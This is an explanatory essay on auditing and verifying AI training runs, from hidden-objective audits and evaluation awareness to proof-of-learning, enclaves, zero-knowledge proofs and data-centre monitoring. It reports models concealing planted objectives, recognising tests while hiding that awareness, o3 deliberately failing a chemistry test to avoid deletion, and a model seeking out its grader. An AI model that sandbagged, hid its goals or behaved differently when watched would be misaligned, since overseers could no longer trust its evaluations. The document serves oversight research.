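An airline reading the aircraft's file would have had no reason to be suspicious, because nearly every aircraft was supposed to have no record of a door plug being removed. The investigators found such records for only six 737s from 2022 to September 2023, at a factory that built at least about 30 aircraft a month. A buyer can check a forged certificate by calling its supposed issuer, but here there was no document to check. A numbered seal across the plug might have helped, because an inspector who found a broken seal and no removal record would have known that something was wrong.

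Work can also go unrecorded in AI training. An engineer may add a folder of data, or restart the run from an older checkpoint, without writing it down. The weights will still load, and the log will look complete to anyone who doesn't know about the change.

### Looking for a planted objective

To measure how much of a model's training can be recovered afterwards, researchers can plant something during training and have other people look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly, even when this did not help the user. They first trained it on documents they had written about invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained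 it to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal its objective.

Four teams had three days to find the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

This result is fair evidence for deeper access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. It was also only one team. The training data contained documents that described the biases in plain language, so any team that searched it had a large advantage. A developer can hand over training data after a run has ended, so the experiment supports keeping and sharing the data more than it supports sending an inspector during the run.

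In a larger follow-up, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) planted 14 behaviours, from flattery to secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Meta's model Llama 3.3. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. Because many of the models readily confessed, the researchers then trained them not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

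The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model for a fixed time and then wrote ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It uses a helper model to write many different fragments of text, which the model under audit continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Even in these favourable conditions, testing the finished model misses some planted behaviours.

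Tools that used access to the weights to read or change the model's internal signals did worse than the best prompting tools, and one that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent. This may be partly because the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool or could not pick out the relevant result from the noise. The results also depended heavily on the training method. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80 per cent of audits of the models trained on documents, but the tool was of little use on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession.

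These percentages don't measure the detection rate for real audits. Ten guesses is generous, but a skilled human team or a stronger agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. The agent also never received the training data, which the three successful teams in the earlier game had. Behaviour that arises by accident may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that researchers planted and then trained the model to conceal.

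### A preference passed on in numbers

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

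The researchers repeated this with a model that had become broadly harmful after training on computer code with security flaws. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or alarming answers to about 10 per cent of neutral questions, while copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers almost never did.

This seems to happen because the two models start from the same weights. The instruction to love owls, or the training on flawed code, slightly changes how the first model produces numbers. When the second model learns to imitate those numbers, its weights shift toward the first model's, and it picks up the unrelated trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for one sufficiently small training step. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so not every machine-written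 dataset poses this risk.

An auditor could read every one of those lists and find nothing wrong. She needs to know which model wrote them. A developer can include this in the travelling record with a single line, but can just as easily leave it out. Testing the finished model works better here, because the preference for owls shows up as soon as somebody asks about animals. But a buyer with no reason to suspect a trait might never ask the right question.

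### When the model recognises the test

Inspection on arrival relies on the product behaving the same way in the test as it does in use. An AI model, unlike a bolt, may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and researchers can measure it roughly by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in one.

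*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, gives the rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 as 1 or 2 per cent. Hobbhahn also compared an early and a late checkpoint from one large reinforcement-learning run and found that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The late checkpoint regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Testing only the late checkpoint would also have found the 20.6 per cent rate, but would not have shown that most of it developed between the two checkpoints.

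Models do not always disclose that they have recognised a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. The newer model was better at recognising tests, but evaluators who relied on its written reasoning would have thought it was worse.

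Signals inside the model can reveal some of this unspoken awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent and spoken awareness at 0.8 per cent.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to check whether recognising a test changes what the model does. When they removed the passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. In this experiment, a test that o3 recognised would therefore have understated the rate of covert actions by nearly half. The true gap may be larger, since deleting the passages doesn't necessarily remove the model's awareness of being tested.

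This weakens the sampling argument for arrival inspection. Suppose the health service's 3,000 test questions produce no dangerous answers, but the model recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and always answers those safely. Only the other 600 answers show how it ordinarily behaves, so the service can rule out a failure rate above about one in 200, instead of one in a thousand. If the model recognises every question as a test, the answers provide no evidence about its ordinary behaviour, however many questions the service asks.

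Testing with real questions that the health service's nurses asked last month is a fairly good remedy. These should be much harder to tell from normal use than an invented scenario about a rogue AI. The remedy helps less with rare and dangerous situations, because there may be no real examples to copy, and with abilities that a model may deliberately hide. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which a hidden note told o3 that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted a failing set of answers.

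Checking during training does not avoid this problem, because models also reason about graders while they train. But a checkpoint from early in the run, when the model mentions tests 2 per cent of the time, may be easier to interpret than the finished model, though the evaluator must allow for its being less capable. Hobbhahn's colleagues also tried to remove the cause by leaving out examples with test-aware reasoning at the start of a small training run. The awareness still increased, so an inspector who read only the starting data would have had little warning of it.

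### Was a given file in the training data?

Checking the health service's promise about patient records depends on a more specific test called membership inference, in which an auditor tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. She usually measures the probability the model assigns to the text, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on.

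Such tests work poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan, Anshuman Suri and colleagues tried several on models with public training data, so they could check every answer, and found that the tests barely beat guessing for most kinds of text. Large models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only once or a few times, so a single document has little detectable effect. Training data is also full of near-copies and common phrases, which makes it hard to say what counts as unseen.

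Jamie Hayes, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a more powerful method, training large numbers of comparison models with and without given texts. They measured how often the test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and in practical settings their method scored below 70 per cent. An auditor could not accuse a developer of breaking a contract on that basis, and could rarely afford to train the comparison models.

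A buyer can do much better by planning ahead. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and colleagues (2024) recommend planting random text, known as canaries, in the data that needs protecting. The health service could add 20 invented patients to its database. For each one, it would generate two random identity numbers, toss a coin to choose which goes in the database, and keep the other secret. When the model arrives, the service would check which number in each pair is more probable under the model.

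If the developer never used the database, the model should assign a higher probability to the planted number in about half the pairs. The chance that it does so in all 20 pairs is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the chance that it does so in 15 or more is about 2 per cent. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the planted records, although they might have reached the developer through a leak. The service must plant the records before anyone copies the database, and it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

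A result near ten out of 20 proves much less. The developer may have used other records, or the model may have seen the canaries once and kept no measurable trace. Suppose the auditor puts the chance that the developer broke its promise at 10 per cent, and that her test detects 30 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest cases. A positive result raises her estimate to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.009), or about 77 per cent. A negative result lowers it only to about 7 per cent.

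### Where the evidence survives

We can ask the same question of each promise a developer might make about a training run. The table assumes that the buyer or auditor has the weights. Its last column lists what someone has to observe or measure during the run, because nobody can reconstruct it later.

| Claim | In the weights | In records | Only at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | The model's size, which gives a rough idea | Logs of chip-hours | Chip activity and power draw to compare with the logs |
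| Data used | Traces of some texts | Files, hashes, the origin of machine-written data | Whether the chips read the files named in the log |
| Data excluded | Sometimes proof of a breach, but not of compliance | A list of all inputs, if it is complete | Whether other files reached the machines |
| Safety training applied | The resulting behaviour, but not its cause | Tasks, graders, attempts and scores | Changes that nobody wrote down |
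| Network isolation | Practically nothing | Network settings and traffic logs | Whether an outside connection worked at the time |
| Discarded runs | Practically nothing | Logs and checkpoints, if the developer kept them | Chips at work on an undeclared run |
| Identity of the delivered weights | Everything, when compared with the hash of the tested file | The signed hash | Nothing |

The entry for compute needs some explanation. A common approximation for pre-training is

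compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

An auditor can count the weights in a model file, but the file doesn't contain the number of tokens the model was trained on. Training a model with 100 billion weights takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ten trillion tokens and twice that for twenty trillion, and the two files would be the same size. The model trained on more tokens would probably score higher on tests, so an auditor could roughly estimate the training compute from the scores. But cleaner data also raises scores, and the estimate leaves out the compute used on abandoned experiments.

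Discarded runs matter because a developer can train many models and deliver one that happens to pass. Suppose a bad model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer trains 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A buyer who tests the delivered model gets a true result, but if she doesn't know about the other 19, it is much weaker evidence of safety than she thinks.

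The identity of the weights is the easiest claim to check afterwards if the buyer has the file. If she can only query the model through an account, she needs evidence from the machines that run it.

The hardest claims to verify are negative ones, that no other data went in, no outside connection worked, and no other run took place. They need a record that leaves nothing out, while one good piece of evidence is enough for a positive claim. The Boeing file could not show that a plug had stayed closed, because opening it without a record left the same paperwork as not opening it. A meter that runs continuously can make omissions harder to hide, but somebody has to install it before the work begins.

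### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

None of these experiments compares auditors who can examine intermediate checkpoints with equally good auditors who can't. Researchers could make this comparison by training a set of models, some with planted faults, and keeping every checkpoint, data file and log. They would then randomly assign auditors to three groups. The first would get only the finished model, the second would also get the training data and logs, and the third would get all of these plus the checkpoints.

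The auditors should not know which models have faults, and the people scoring their reports should not know which group wrote each one. The fault-free models are essential for measuring false alarms, which auditors with more material may raise more often. Every group also needs the same amount of time, or the checkpoint group might do better only because it worked longer.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose auditors without checkpoints find 58 per cent of the faults, the best rate in AuditBench, and checkpoints raise this to 75 per cent. Researchers would need about 120 independent audits of faulty models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is far too many audits for human teams working three days on each, but AI agents could do them. The researchers would also need many different models,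 because repeated audits of the same model are not independent.

If the second and third groups did equally well, Apollo's case for checkpoint evaluations would be much weaker, and a buyer could reasonably settle for the data and logs. If the third group did clearly better, developers would have good reason to keep checkpoints for auditors. That wouldn't prove that auditors need to be present during training, since they could examine stored checkpoints afterward. A fourth group could test this by working during training, with the power to ask for extra measurements before the next stage began.

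The main weakness of this design is that planted faults may not resemble the scheming that worries Apollo. Researchers could partly address this by including faults that arise by accident, for example from broken graders that reward cheating. They would know the grader was broken, but not what the model would learn from it.

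## Testing a training record by repeating or proving parts of the computation

An auditor who receives checkpoints and logs after a training run needs to know whether they are genuine. Since training is a calculation, she can repeat part of it to check, if she has the inputs and enough chips.

### Proof-of-learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues built a scheme on this idea and called it proof-of-learning. As Su, Yao and colleagues describe in *OVIG* (2026), the trainer records the settings, the order of the data and the intermediate states, so that a verifier can replay selected updates. For the health-service run, it might work like this:

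1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into 1,000 segments. Each checkpoint includes the optimiser state, the running averages that many training methods use to set the next adjustment, because nobody can resume the run exactly without it.
2. The developer hashes the checkpoints, the ordered list of data and the settings, and gives the hashes to the auditor, which fixes the record.
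3. The auditor then picks some segments at random. If she picked them earlier, the developer could do only those segments honestly.
4. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint and the data. The auditor checks them against the hashes and runs the training steps herself.
5. She compares her weights with the developer's next checkpoint and accepts the segment if the difference is below a fixed limit.

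Suppose the developer trained on patient records in 50 of the 1,000 segments and listed other data for them. By the sampling formula, 59 random replays have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one false segment. The auditor then repeats only about 6 per cent of the training, but this still takes a little over one million chip-hours, compared with 18 million in the developer's logs. She may have to rent the chips from the same cloud company.

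Replay works less well if the developer cheats only briefly. If only one segment is false, an auditor who replays 59 segments has a 6 per cent chance of catching it, and would need to replay 950 for a 95 per cent chance. At the speed assumed earlier, the 18,000 chip-hours in one segment are enough to put about 43 billion tokens through a model with 100 billion weights, and those tokens could easily include patient records.

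Shorter segments make cheating easier to catch. If the developer splits the run into 10,000 segments, the same cheating covers ten of them, and 590 replays, which take the same amount of compute as before, have about a 46 per cent chance of catching it. But the developer then has to store ten times as many checkpoints, at roughly a terabyte each for a model of that size.

Other researchers later found ways to forge the records that early schemes of this kind relied on.

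### Why honest replays differ

The auditor needs a limit in the last step because two computers often get slightly different results even when both do the computation correctly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

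Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces most of the differences between AI chips' results to this effect. A chip's circuits determine how it groups the numbers it adds, and the grouping differs between chip generations. Above that level, the software chooses the order, which can change with the software version or the number of requests the chip handles at once. In Cankaya's tests, a major update of the software library changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

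Most of these differences are predictable, even though they look random. When Cankaya kept the chip model, software, number format and division of work the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on chips rented from different cloud companies. The only unpredictable results came from a few routines that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted every bit of a model's internal values on several types of Nvidia chip. An auditor who knew the exact set-up could therefore demand a perfect match.

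However, Cankaya studied models answering prompts, and training is harder to repeat. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so rounding differences can build up, and the chips constantly combine their results over a network. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that exactly repeatable training adds an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. But developers often split each layer of a large model across several chips, and the available settings for making that exactly repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. Most replay schemes therefore accept an approximate match.

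Allowing differences up to a limit weakens the check, because tampering that changes the result by less than the limit will pass. Su and colleagues measured the effect with an attack that alters training slightly so that the model gives chosen wrong answers. They used it against a check in the style of proof-of-learning, which reduces the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, no attack succeeded when the verifier replayed one step at a time. With segments of 400 steps, 31 per cent succeeded, and with 2,000 steps, all did. The success rate rises because rounding differences in honest training grow with segment length, so the limit has to grow too. On an image model, ResNet-152, 60 per cent of attacks succeeded even with single steps.

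Testing the finished model would probably not have exposed this tampering. In a separate trial on Qwen3-4B, the attacker changed all ten predictions it targeted, while the model's overall accuracy moved by 0.024 percentage points.

### OVIG: comparing gradients

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for an owner who takes an openly available model and pays another firm to train it further. Their main change to proof-of-learning is that the verifier compares gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how a small change to that weight would affect the error. After replaying a segment, the verifier computes one gradient at its own end point and another at the end point the provider claimed, using the same batch of data for both.

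Su and colleagues then sort the differences and check them at 23 points, from the smallest to the largest. This is much more likely than a single average to reveal a big change to a few weights. They prefer gradients to weights because some steps in the training software shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

OVIG's limits were set by running the same honest training on ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD, recording the largest differences, and tripling them. In tests, a cheating provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with less precision than it had declared, or altered the input data. OVIG caught every case in the segments that the verifiers opened. The attack on chosen answers, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B without a check, never succeeded within OVIG's limits.

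Honest providers rarely failed. Before the researchers tripled the limits, OVIG rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps. With the tripled limits, the worst rate was 1.1 per cent, when they set the limits on one dataset and used them on another. But at 1.1 per cent per segment, a provider with 25 segments under audit would have about a one in four chance of at least one false rejection.

The perfect detection rate applies only to opened segments. In the run that Su and colleagues use to estimate costs, a million steps form 500 segments and the verifiers open 25, so a single false segment would escape detection 95 per cent of the time. OVIG is meant to make up for this by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if any opened segment fails. For Su and colleagues' small job, the deposit has to be about $493 if the verifiers open 5 per cent of the segments, and $2,436 if they open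 1 per cent. This should deter a provider that wants to save on computing. It is less convincing as a deterrent to a firm with a secret worth millions, because somebody would have to guess the secret's value to set the deposit.

OVIG also does not keep the training data private, because the verifiers need it along with the starting model and the checkpoints. A majority of the verifiers must be honest. A company that rents a plant to fine-tune an open model might accept these conditions, but the developer in the health-service case probably would not.

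### AFTUNE: replay without showing the weights

A customer who pays to fine-tune a provider's secret model can't repeat any of the training to check it, because the provider won't share the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating a piece of the training on the provider's premises, inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the other software on the machine is not supposed to read or change. The enclave sends the customer only the result of the check.

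Enclaves are slow and have too little memory for a large model. When Jin and colleagues ran the training of a small image model entirely inside one, training took 31 times as long as normal. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore runs the training on ordinary chips and divides the record into smaller blocks. A language model passes data through a stack of layers, so AFTUNE divides the record by layer as well as by training step. One block might cover four layers over eight steps.

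During training, the provider stores and hashes the values that cross the edges of each block. The enclave can later load one block, confirm the hashes, repeat the calculation and check that the results match within a tolerance. Neighbouring blocks share the values at their common edge, so a provider that falsifies one block has to make it fit the next one.

Jin and colleagues calculated how often random checks would catch different attacks on a training job with 2,048 examples for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. If the provider skips half the steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks gives a 99.3 per cent chance of detection. If it poisons a tenth of the data, checking 20 per cent of the blocks at random gives only a 35.9 per cent chance. Checking just 10 per cent of the blocks, all where the changed data enters the model, raises that to 97.8 per cent. If the provider alters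 10 per cent of the weights in a single step, the chance is 50 per cent even if the customer checks half of all blocks.

A customer who knows which problems worry her can therefore do much better than random sampling, as long as the provider can't guess where she'll look. Jin and colleagues advise her to wait until training has ended, because early checks might show the provider what she tends to look at. Waiting is safer here, provided that the provider has already handed over its hashes.

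The stored values take up a lot of space. For Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights, the setting that used the least storage needed 179 gigabytes for 2,048 examples, or about 87 terabytes per million. AFTUNE's tolerance seems reasonably safe for training, because the successful poisoning attacks that Jin and colleagues tested needed changes far larger than the rounding errors. It was not safe for checking the model's answers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, because some attacks made changes no larger than the rounding errors. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers when checking answers.

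### Training Witnesses: replay during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the replay into the training run itself, so the verifier doesn't need her own cluster. At every step, a program running alongside the training software records fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It makes each fingerprint by combining the weights into a smaller set of numbers by a fixed rule and hashing the result. It also hashes the optimiser state and the batch of data, then adds these fingerprints and hashes to a signed chain in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one.

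The program draws a random number to decide whether to test that step only after the fingerprints are in the chain. In 1 per cent of cases it restores the earlier state, repeats the update and compares the results. The chance that it will replay at least one false update is 1 per cent if there is only one, and about 95 per cent if there are 300.

The verifier receives the chain and checks that the fingerprint after each step matches the one before the next step. She can also fingerprint the delivered weights and look for that fingerprint in the chain. The data record may be the most useful part for the health service. It contains a hash for every short run of tokens used in training, so the service could hash passages from its own patient records and search for matches. This would find copied records but not reworded ones.

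Liu and Sharma tested their method by adding, removing and swapping training text. When they changed as much text as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the method detected the changes almost every time. A statistical method that looks for signs of memorisation could not reliably detect added text. They also tried to alter a small model without changing its fingerprint, but could not meaningfully change its answers without the method detecting it.

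These results depend on a program that runs on the trainer's machine. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its signing keys, and assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for researchers submitting models to a public leaderboard, which is the use Liu and Sharma have in mind. A large developer with skilled security engineers and a contract at stake would have more reason to try to break the program. A mathematical proof could replace the scrambled program, but it would be slower.

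| System | Model used to measure cost | Extra cost | Where the replay happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG, by Su and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, training 24.9 million of its weights | 14.3% more computation, including replay of 5% of segments | On the verifiers' machines |
| AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 11–28% more training time, before any replay | In an enclave at the provider |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 18–36% more training time, before any replay | In an enclave at the provider |
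| Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | A model with 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, including replay of 1% of updates | On the trainer's machines |

The overhead of these methods on 10,000 chips is hard to estimate. Su and colleagues measured OVIG's overhead on one consumer graphics card and used the results to model a longer run, while Liu and Sharma used two data-centre GPUs. Jin and colleagues found that AFTUNE's relative overhead fell as models grew, which is encouraging, but larger runs also have more network traffic and more ways for rounding to differ. The main experiments covered pre-training and fine-tuning on fixed data. To replay reinforcement learning, the auditor would also need the model's attempts and the grader's scores, and some way to check that those were genuine.

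### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The developer could publish hashes of its starting weights, data and final weights. It would then prove that it holds files with those hashes, and that the agreed training steps turn the starting weights and data into the final weights. The auditor would not see the weights or the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the original work.

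Roughly, the developer writes the calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the values in them. The proof system then tests the equations at random points, using a method that would almost certainly fail if even one value were false. A proof that covers every step would therefore almost certainly expose a single false segment, which random replays can miss.

Computing the proof is the slow part. As of June 2026, the largest model in the training proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list was OPT-13B, with 13 billion weights. The proof took about 250 seconds on an A100 chip and covered one training step using LoRA, a method that changes only a small set of added weights. Proving 10,000 such steps one after another would take about 29 days. For full training, their examples only reach models with tens of millions of weights.

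Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite an estimate by Baker, Kulp and colleagues that existing proof methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. If the health-service developer had to do that extra work on its own 10,000 chips, a 90-day run would take more than 120,000 years. According to the same estimate, the developer could also no longer keep the model's architecture secret.

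These proof systems also need exact arithmetic, so the developer first has to convert the model's rounded numbers into a different format. The proof then covers a calculation that is close to what the chips did but not identical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think this is acceptable for a model's answers but not for training, where the aim is to verify what the chips calculated.

Their own design would make the training exactly repeatable, have the developer commit to intermediate results as it goes, and require proofs only for steps an auditor picks. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built it, and they list thirteen open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which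 use only some of their weights for each token. Because only some steps would be proved, short episodes of cheating could again go undetected.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 proposed mechanisms. That seems right for full training runs of large models, but proving one small fine-tuning job, or a few disputed steps, is much closer to practical.

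### Hardware attestation

A customer who relies on AFTUNE needs to know that the enclave is real and running the right program, which hardware attestation is meant to show. When the machine starts, a small program built into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the program that will do the work. The chip stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software can't overwrite them.

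The auditor then sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, using a secret key that goes back to its manufacture. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key, so the auditor can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Finally, she compares the measurements with hashes of the software she has reviewed.

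A measurement usually covers the program but not everything the program reads later. If the training software loads whatever files are in a folder, the measurement will be the same for medical textbooks and for patient records. To cover the data, the program also has to hash its inputs and sign the hashes, as AIBoMGen does. The auditor also needs to review the program, and to review it again whenever the developer changes it, because a chip can correctly attest to software that has a serious flaw.

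The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a false key or lose control of a real one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies make such hardware. They consider this a serious weakness for international agreements, because a government may not want to rely on a chip company in a rival country.

The facility's operator is a more immediate concern because it has physical access to the machines. It can open the case, attach instruments to the wires between the processor and its memory, or disturb the power supply. Chip designers protect enclaves mainly against hostile software and often don't guarantee protection against attacks like these. If the operator extracts the signing key from one chip, it may be able to sign false measurements on an ordinary computer, and the auditor would see a valid signature. Jin and colleagues exclude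 attacks on the enclave from their analysis, even though the cloud provider they want to check houses it.

In the health-service case, the cloud company might have little reason to help the developer cheat, unless it is a large investor in the developer, as Amazon is in Anthropic. The auditor could ask for the replay to take place in a third company's data centre, where neither firm can touch the machines. The developer would then have to trust an enclave there to keep its weights secret.

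Ansari argues that hardware for this purpose should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because making it impossible is too high a standard. That is sensible, but somebody then has to visit the data centre and look for signs of tampering. Attestation can reduce the number of visits but can't replace all of them if the operator is under suspicion.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

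Even a flawless proof of every step would show only that the final weights came from files with certain hashes, not that the files contained what their labels said. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about programs that fetch information from the web, which can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is accurate. If a vendor sold the developer real patient records as invented clinical notes, the proof would be correct even though the promise to the health service had been broken. To detect this, someone would have to search the files or find out how the vendor had produced them.

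The specification may also be inadequate. A proof of a run that used Anthropic's faulty reinforcement-learning environments would have shown that the model trained on the broken tasks as planned. If the contract with the health service counts only the computation in the final run, the developer can prove that it stayed under the limit without counting months of experiments.

Finally, a proof covers only the run it was made for. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned one as a failure, which prevents a trainer from repeating a dishonest run until the random checks happen to miss the false steps. But the trainer can still train other models without registering them. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches to regulating large training runs have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm that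 developers have disclosed every relevant run. In the health-service case, a perfect proof for the declared run would account for 18 million chip-hours, but the auditor would still not know how the other 3.6 million were used.

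## What measurements inside a data centre add

To find out what the chips did in the missing 3.6 million chip-hours, the auditor needs evidence from the building of how many chips it holds, how much electricity they drew, and what crossed the network. But the operator has other customers and the developer has secrets, so neither will want an inspector reading everything on the machines. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with a missile factory in the 1980s and agreed to station inspectors at the gate.

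### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from 1 June 1988, banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and rail cars. The SS-25 differed mainly in having three stages instead of two and a second stage that was 20 centimetres longer.

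American inspectors could not enter the plant, but up to 30 of them could live beside it, watch its exits day and night, and patrol the perimeter. They could weigh and measure any rail car large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and image its contents. The Soviet side had proposed these instruments. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a missile and look inside its open canister, to check that an SS-25 canister did not hold a banned SS-20. If 50 missiles left in a year and one was banned, eight openings would have only a 16 per cent chance of finding it, so the inspectors needed the images too.

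The first 24 inspectors reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. A year after the treaty took effect, their X-ray machine for rail cars, CargoScan, still needed buildings, safety tests and Soviet approval. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether it was ready, and Lifflander (2015) describes the departure of a missile during this dispute as a rare low point for the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the machine was working by the end of that month, after technical changes that met Soviet concerns. By then the inspectors had been at the gate for 21 months, so a ninety-day training run that started when they arrived would have finished long before the machine worked.

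The treaty allowed this monitoring for up to 13 years, and gave Soviet inspectors the same right at a former rocket-motor plant in Utah. Both sides would have lost the right early if the Soviet Union had gone a year without making missiles that looked like banned ones. The INF monitoring ended in 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty until it expired in December 2009. START's own annex on gate-monitoring equipment appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles, and Structures*. Its successor, New START, replaced the permanent monitors with advance notice of missiles leaving the plant, a unique number on each missile and a limited number of visits to bases. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew.

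Votkinsk shows that inspectors can check a factory's output without seeing how it makes anything. A data centre's output is harder to check, because a terabyte of weights can leave through a cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket. The Votkinsk inspectors also knew the dimensions of the missile, while a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one.

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting starts with the chips, which are harder to hide than a file. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 × 10¹² operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Real jobs run more slowly than the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. At 40 per cent, the calculation is

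10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

The declared run would occupy 20,000 chips for 146 days. If the auditor finds 25,000 such chips in the hall, the other 5,000 could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. This is a quarter of the compute in the declared run, but about 80 times what was used to train GPT-3.

The result depends heavily on the utilisation. The next table keeps the 25,000 chips and the 146 days and changes only that figure.

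| Utilisation | What the hall could do | Left after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.00 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
| 35% | 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 38% | 1.19 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 42% | 1.31 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

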